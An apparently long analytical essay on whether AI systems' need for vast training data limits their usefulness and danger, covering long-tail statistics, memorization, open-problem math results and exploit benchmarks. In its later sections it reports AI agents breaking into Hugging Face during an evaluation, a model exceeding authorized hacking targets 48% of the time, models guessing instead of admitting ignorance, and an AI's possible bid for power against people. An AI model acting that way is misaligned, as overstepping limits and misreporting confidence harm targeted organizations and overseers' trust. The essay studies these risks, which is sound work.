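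In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argues that broad coverage makes economic sense because AI companies can spread the cost of training on common office tasks over billions of sessions. No person lives long enough to get such broad training. He takes the companies' growing revenue as a sign that covering common tasks is already very valuable. He thinks how far coverage can go depends more on the job than on AI. Bank tellers and travel agents did work predictable enough for older technology to automate, but software engineers deal with unfamiliar problems every day. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

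### How often something new turns up

Developers can estimate how often a system will meet something new without knowing what it will be. Suppose a delivery robot has recorded a million situations, and 10,000 of them are the only one of their kind. The chance that its next situation is of a new kind is then about 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

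chance that the next situation is new ≈ kinds observed exactly once ÷ number of observations

To see why it works, take a kind of situation with probability p. The probability that it appears exactly once in n observations is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n leaves p × (1 − p)^(n−1), which is the probability that this kind is absent from the first n − 1 observations and appears in the next one. Summing over all kinds shows that the expected share of observations whose kind appears only once equals the chance that the nth observation is of a new kind.

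The estimate is reliable for large samples. According to a bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the probability that the unseen share exceeds its average by more than ε is at most e^(−ε²n). For a million observations and an excess of half a percentage point, this limit is about one in 70 billion.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's.

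How quickly more data reduces the unseen share depends on the tail. Suppose the frequency of the r-th most common kind of situation falls as r^(−a). With a = 2, for example, the tenth most common kind is a hundredth as frequent as the most common. After n observations, a system has probably met the kinds with a frequency above about 1/n, which are those up to rank n^(1/a). All the kinds beyond some rank R have a combined frequency proportional to R^(1−a). Substituting n^(1/a) for R gives:

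unseen share ∝ n^(−(1 − 1/a))

Hutter (2021) derived this result in *Learning Curve Theory* for a learner that only memorizes. When a is smaller, the tail is heavier and coverage takes more training data.

| Tail exponent a | Data needed to cut the unseen share tenfold | Data needed to cut it a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times as much | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
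| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 1.1 | 100 billion times | 10^22 times |

Some jobs have no such tail. If a clerk handles 1,000 kinds of form, all equally common, the share of kinds still unseen after n forms is about e^(−n/1,000), which falls tenfold with every 2,300 more forms. The table also assumes that developers collect data at random. If they know what is missing, they can search for it and need far less data, as with rare animals in image collections.

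### From single steps to whole tasks

Even a small share of unseen situations can cause trouble in a long task. If 1% of steps involve something new, and the steps are independent, the chance of meeting nothing new in 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 90% means cutting the unseen share to 0.1%, and raising it to 99% means cutting the share to 0.01%. With a tail exponent of 1.5, these cuts need 1,000 times and a million times as much data, respectively.

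The steps of a real task are not independent, though, so long tasks are easier to cover than this suggests. If the situation changes only every ten steps, a task of 100 steps contains ten situations, and the chance that none is new is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

A new situation also doesn't always lead to failure. The chance of failing at a step because it is unfamiliar is:

unseen share × share of new situations that the system gets wrong

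Handling nine out of ten new situations correctly helps a system as much as a tenfold cut in the share of situations it hasn't seen in training. With an exponent of 1.5, that cut would take 1,000 times as much data. Coverage and generalization can therefore substitute for each other, but when the tail is heavy, coverage soon becomes more expensive than generalization.

Developers of self-driving cars face this problem. Tech Brew (2026) quotes an industry figure named Olson, who says that trying to collect every unusual case doesn't work well because the tail of such cases is "so darn long". He says a 16-year-old fresh from driver's education has seen very little but can reason through entirely new situations. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) similarly warns that driving, finding failures and fixing them one at a time may never make a car safe enough if the tail of surprises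 is heavy enough.

### Why rare cases take so much data

A long-tailed dataset contains many examples that are the only one of their kind. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, worked out what the best possible learner should do with them. Suppose a collection of 50,000 bird photographs includes one heron in thick fog. Memorizing it will probably help with later pictures if foggy herons make up one in 50,000 photographs, but is almost useless if they make up one in a billion. A learner can't tell from a single example which is true, so to be right about examples of the first kind, it has to memorize both kinds.

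Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model gets it right after training on that example but would probably get it wrong if that example were left out. He considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of case, where the frequency of the r-th most common kind is proportional to 1/r. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, so by the Good–Turing estimate, about 17% of new cases will be of a kind not seen in training. If there are ten equally common labels to guess from, even the best learner gets about 15% of new cases wrong. A learner that did not fit the one-time examples would get about another 7% of new cases wrong.

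Some experiments support the theory. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can depend on any single example, lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on a standard set of house-number images. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorized examples from training sets lowered accuracy significantly. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual pictures, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training picture made the model much less accurate on the test picture. But according to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

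Feldman's result means that memorization is not in itself a sign of poor learning. But it assumes that the learner can't work out the label of a rare case from the other examples. Nobody can work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays, but someone who knows what herons look like may recognize one in fog without having seen one in fog before. Supporters of the deficit view can therefore accept the result and still argue that a better learner would have less to memorize.

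Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply a similar idea to skills. They suppose that a model's abilities consist of separate units, or quanta, such as knowing a fact or continuing a numbered list. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If learning a quantum takes 100 examples, and the quantum helps to predict only one token in a billion, the model needs 100 billion tokens to learn it. Most of those tokens involve only skills it already has. If so, models need vast data largely because some skills are rarely useful, which fits the view that this need only makes training expensive.

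If each quantum takes τ examples and the training set has D tokens, the share of predictions that need a quantum the model lacks is proportional to:

(D/τ)^(−(1 − 1/a))

Only the ratio of D to τ matters here, so needing a thousandth as many examples of each skill helps as much as having 1,000 times more data. At a = 1.5, either change cuts the missing share only tenfold. Learning each skill from fewer examples therefore isn't enough to cover a heavy tail. If people handle rare situations well, they probably do so partly by reasoning from what they already know, as Olson's young driver does.

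Michaud and colleagues tested this mechanism by training small networks on 500 artificial subtasks of varying frequency. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least common, but their overall error fell smoothly. For real language models, they estimated a tail exponent of about 1.08 from the rate at which loss falls with model size. They also grouped tokens by the skill that a small model seemed to use to predict them, which gave an estimate of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. If the real exponent is between these estimates, cutting the missing share tenfold takes at least 100,000 times as much data.

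These exponents are too uncertain to show how much training broad coverage would take. In real models, most predictions improved gradually with scale, so skills may not come in separate units. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) examines artificial data in which small parts combine into larger ones, as words combine into phrases. The frequencies of the parts determined how quickly error eventually fell in classification, but not in next-token prediction. The distribution of rare skills in text may also differ from the distribution of rare situations in a particular job, which nobody can infer from a language model's loss.

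### When there are no data to collect

Reed objects that the necessary practice data do not exist for most tasks. Programming is an exception because the code that people publish online is the work itself. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. He writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of investment in a young company). He compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. For example, he says Anthropic's Claude can write convincing advice about the board game *Dominion* but isn't very good at playing it.

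In his view, better sample efficiency would not help if there is no relevant data. He also doubts that developers can simulate what is missing, for two reasons. First, a system that practices in a simulation needs a reliable way to tell whether it has succeeded, and proxies for success can be misleading. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can simulate exactly how customers will respond to a new product, because their preferences emerge only when they choose whether to buy it.

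Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and "zero" is probably too strong. People negotiate their first business deal without practicing that exact task, using what they learned elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra also had no practice on the private ARC-AGI-3 games, although those games gave it much quicker feedback than a business deal would. Reed's argument is more convincing for tasks with slow or private results, but even there it shows a difficulty in getting data, not a permanent limit. He expects companies to get the data by deploying models throughout the economy. Coverage would then be slower and more expensive, but still possible.

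A second objection is that the Good–Turing estimate assumes that future situations come from the same source as past ones. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that every software update or change in a car's surroundings may invalidate its earlier record. A system's own actions can also lead it into unfamiliar situations. Recordings of good drivers rarely show a car halfway onto the sidewalk, so a system trained on them may have hardly any data for the situation it faces after a small mistake. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because the system practices recovering from its own mistakes, but this is possible only where developers can let it make mistakes.

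Broad training coverage is harder to achieve when a system faces opponents. The adversaries that beat KataGo steered it into positions that rarely came up in ordinary play. A system that has seen 99% of situations in training may still be unsafe if someone is looking for the other 1%.

### New situations with familiar parts

Training data could cover many more situations if a system can combine things it learned separately. Suppose two unusual features of a situation each occur once in 10,000 observations, independently of each other. They occur together once in 100 million, so a dataset of 10 million observations contains about 1,000 examples of each feature but probably none of both together. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflections of red lights. A self-driving car's training data may not include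 this combination, but it probably includes children, raincoats and red lights.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, tested when networks can do this. Each input was three images of handwritten digits, and the network had to give their sum. Some digits were much rarer than others in training, with 9 the rarest. Every test input included at least one 9, so most of the test combinations had never appeared in training. A network that processed each digit separately and then combined the results was accurate once it had seen each digit often enough. A network that processed the three images together did much worse.

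They also added handwritten characters that each appeared exactly once in training. The first kind of network could handle new inputs containing two of these characters, but only if it had memorized the characters. When they used a strong penalty on large weights to prevent memorization, the network did much worse. Memorizing rare parts can therefore help a network generalize to new combinations. They proved a similar result for a simple linear model, which automatically combines parts correctly.

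Real networks don't always combine what they have learned so well. Wang and colleagues' transformers, for example, failed to chain facts they had learned only separately. Parts can also interact. A car that recognizes children and red lights separately might miss a child whose raincoat reflects a red light. So covering the parts in training makes generalization easier, but not unnecessary.

### Noticing and recovering

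A system may not need to know what to do in a new situation if it can recognize that the situation is new and get help. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, each with a 1% chance of being unfamiliar, and the system notices nine out of ten unfamiliar steps and recovers. The chance that a step is unfamiliar and goes unnoticed is then only 0.1%, which raises the chance of getting through the task without such a step from 37% to 90%. The system also has to avoid false alarms. If it wrongly stops on 1% of familiar steps, it will ask for unnecessary help about once per task.

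Current training can make models less likely to detect gaps in their knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for one co-author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They explain that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. Changing the scoring could help. If a wrong answer lost three points, for example, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model's confidence was above 75%.

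Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answers are right, so the model may already have the information it needs to do better. But detecting uncertainty about a fact is easier than detecting that a whole plan rests on a mistake. KataGo, for example, kept estimating a high chance of winning through most of the games it lost to the ring attack.

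Getting help also has to work in practice. For self-driving cars, Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" but says companies need to take its effectiveness seriously. A bookkeeping program can wait until morning for an answer, but a car on a highway may have only a few seconds, so it must at least be able to stop safely in a situation it has never encountered.

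## What do dangerous tasks require, and what have models done on problems without precedent?

A system that handles unfamiliar situations badly can still do serious harm if the harmful task is mostly familiar, or if the system can fail many times before it succeeds. So how reassuring the deficit view is depends on how much of the task is new and on the consequences of a failed attempt.

### Four kinds of dangerous task

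| Dangerous task | What is new in it | Cost of a failed attempt | If the deficit view is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse that repeats known methods, such as fraud | Little beyond the details of the victim | Usually small | Almost no protection, because training can cover the steps |
| Finding new software flaws | The flaw itself, though many flaws are of known types | Some computation, if the attacker works on a private copy | Fewer successes per attempt, which more attempts can offset |
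| Automating AI research | The ideas and the results of experiments | From minutes of computation to a full training run | Faster engineering, but weak judgment about what to study and what results mean |
| A sustained bid for power against people who adapt | The opponents' responses, which keep changing | Possibly discovery and shutdown | The most protection, because the system keeps meeting new situations and may get only one try |

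Suppose a system has a 5% chance of breaking into a program on each attempt. If it can make 100 independent attempts on a private copy, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If the first failure alerts the victim, who then blocks further attempts, the chance stays at 5%. Retrying also works only if the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. With software this is easy, because the attacker can see whether the attack ran.

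Training data may contain little about a method that people know well, because some methods depend on manual skill that nobody writes down. If the deficit view is right, poor generalization offers a little more protection in those cases than the first row suggests.

Reed compares a system that has improved only inside a data center to himself playing *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, and the plan is useless within minutes of meeting other players. But the protection in the last row also has limits. Some parts of a bid for power, such as stealing money or breaking into computers, belong in the first two rows. And deploying models throughout the economy, as Reed expects companies to do, would give them experience of the negotiation and management that a bid for power would need.

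### Mathematics that nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems are a good test of what models can do without precedent, because no answer exists for models to memorize. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogs Erdős problems, chose them from 652 unsolved ones for their importance and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline library of mathematics papers.

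GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The test probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. An 18-page proof of another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines in Lean.

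The repeated attempts show how much Astra's results depended on luck. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts at the other problems and solved none. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be 14 in 192, or about 7%, and ten successes in ten attempts on two problems would almost never happen. So some problems were well within Astra's ability and most were not, while retrying helped with the few in between. The 172 failures suggest an average chance of success below about 2% per attempt on the unsolved problems.

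By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which on October 6 released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of those it posed. Only 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14 others. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and affected the other two.

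Outsiders can't yet judge how independently the model worked. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, considers such claims unverified until others can replicate them. Several mathematicians suspect that the model also proposed some of the questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If so, its success rate may be a poor guide to how it would do on other people's questions. Epoch AI's test avoids this difficulty because Bloom chose the problems in advance and every failure counts.

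Even a Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, does not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem. OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, but has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee examines it.

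On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that determines how prime numbers are spaced. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, two tools confirmed that the proof matched it, and several independent programs checked the steps.

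IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the project toward a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In August, Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis, though it raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof. A failure by current models is therefore weak evidence about what models will be able to do a few months later.

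### Search, generalization or both

Some of these successes look like the product of search, in which a system tries many possibilities and keeps what works. Leech and colleagues count 78 of the 372 October results as counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, and a system can sometimes find one by testing many candidates. The Riemann proof also contained much that it didn't need. According to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, one team compressed it to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length.

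But blind search could not have found these proofs. If a proof took 1,000 steps and had only two plausible options at each one, there would be about 10^301 possible sequences of steps. Lean can reject an invalid step, but it can't identify which valid step leads toward the goal. The model has to pick out promising steps in a problem that nobody has solved. This requires generalization, although within a subject in which models have had a great deal of training.

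It is harder to say how far the models went beyond what they had learned. In August, OpenAI presented ten results by Astra as solutions to problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. One of the October manuscripts, about the function in the Riemann hypothesis, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Human mathematicians also combine existing methods, and finding a combination that works can be a major advance. Such results fit a moderate form of the deficit view, in which models can handle new problems whose parts are familiar.

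Choosing the problem was also part of the difficulty. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, proved one of the same results after users directed them to it. These models could evidently do more than anyone had asked of them, although knowing that a problem has a solution is a useful hint.

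Whether an attacker's system searched or generalized makes no difference to the victim, but it matters for predicting what a model could do next. If a model succeeds mainly by searching, the danger grows with the number of attempts an attacker can make, and stays mainly in areas where success is easy to check. If it relies more on generalization, the danger also extends to tasks that allow only one attempt. The mathematical results are therefore better evidence about a model's ability to find software flaws than about its ability to outmaneuver people.

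### Attacks on new software

If the deficit view is right, models should do worse on recently discovered flaws than on older ones, and they do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports tests in which a model turns a known flaw into an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. On a test that used older flaws, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because the models might have met those flaws in training, OpenAI made another test from flaws dating from June to August 2026. On that test, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. The new test may also be harder in other ways, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

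Even the lower scores could be enough for an attacker, who may need only one working exploit. If an attacker tries ten new flaws and the results are independent, a 39% success rate gives a 99% chance of at least one exploit, and Sol's 5.5% gives a 43% chance. A model that generalizes poorly can therefore still be dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet patched their software.

During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI adds that, in expert-led assessments without the usual safeguards, Astra used unknown flaws to run its own code in well-protected browsers. These are the developer's own results, but they are evidence against the idea that a model that needs vast training data can only repeat known attacks.

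Breaking into one program is only part of an attack on an organization. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on simulated network attacks in April and May 2026. Attacking a whole network takes many linked steps, so these tests are closer to real misuse than tests of single exploits. But unless someone is defending the simulated network, we learn little from them about how a model would cope with defenders who adapt.

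### Could inefficient systems invent efficient ones?

In AI research, a program can check whether code runs or a model's loss falls, but it takes judgment to decide whether a question is worth asking or an experiment supports its conclusion. In a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did the engineering for research projects, but the projects' original authors rejected the results. This is what we would expect if models do best where they can check their answers, though the study predates Astra.

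Such systems could still help make AI more sample-efficient. Experiments with data-saving methods, like those of Kim and colleagues, cost much less than training a frontier model, and each produces a numerical result, so an AI system could run thousands of them and keep the methods that work, even if most of its ideas are bad. If inefficient systems helped find a better learning method in this way, the deficit view would no longer offer any reassurance.

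Reed doubts that this would happen inside a data center. He argues that developers can't tell which of two learning methods is better without testing both on varied real problems, and that a system cut off from the world would only get better at its own benchmarks. He also thinks AI companies owe much of their past progress to better data and have a weak record of improving algorithms.

His objection is strongest for methods meant to work on every kind of task. Researchers may not need such a complete set of problems to improve sample efficiency. They could withhold whole subjects from training, or generate new kinds of games, and measure how quickly a model learns them. A harder obstacle is that a method may save data in a small model but not in a large one, and testing it at full scale is expensive.

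### What inefficiency implies for risk

People who agree that current systems learn inefficiently still disagree about how dangerous those systems are. Vladimir Nesov, Steven Byrnes and others, for example, disagreed about this on the forum LessWrong in mid-2026.

Nesov thinks that present methods will probably lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as models grow from about ten trillion weights to a quadrillion. In his view, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets models learn useful skills despite their inefficiency. Without a further breakthrough, he expects "a hobbled kind of AGI" that is slow to learn deep skills and so doesn't quickly lead to superintelligence. But he thinks someone could invent a better method at any time, and developers could then apply it to frontier models within a year.

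Byrnes expects the important change to come from different algorithms. He argues that no existing algorithm can do what the brain does, even with the same data. He has guessed that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run an AI system at human level and human speed. If he is right, the cost of training today's models is a poor guide to the cost of training a later and more dangerous kind, and governments could not control that kind just by monitoring large data centers. Nesov doubts that so little hardware would be enough. According to the post they were discussing, most plausible ways of closing the data gap would take more computation.

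Yarrow Bouchard, whose position the post summarizes, concludes that AGI isn't near because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes replied that this is compatible with his own view, since he also thinks something fundamental is missing. They differ more about how worried people should be. Bouchard's argument depends on how long the missing idea will take to find, which we can't tell from the present gap. The argument is also about AGI, which isn't needed to commit fraud or find software flaws.

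The Riemann proof has revived the argument. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, who called the result the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The article also considers the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof is strong evidence that systems that need vast training data can help produce important new knowledge, but much weaker evidence that they could defeat people trying to stop them, because the goal was fixed, a program could check the answer and a mathematician chose the approach.

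### When poor generalization causes the harm

A system that generalizes poorly can also be dangerous because it fails. People tend to rely on a system that has handled thousands of ordinary cases well, and they may have stopped checking its work by the time an unusual one comes up. Its confidence estimates may give no warning, as when KataGo kept predicting that it would win games it was losing. If many organizations use the same model, its copies may make the same mistake at the same time, whereas human operators would be more likely to make different ones.

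The same weakness could affect what a model has learned not to do. Developers also use examples to train models to refuse harmful requests and stay within the limits that users set. A model might therefore meet a situation in which its skills still work but its restraint does not. The deficit view gives no reason to expect both to fail together, since the training data may cover a dangerous skill much more broadly than the restraint that should control it.

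OpenAI tested one form of this restraint by giving models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and checking whether they went beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Because developers already knew to look for this failure, Astra's result is good evidence about it but much weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.
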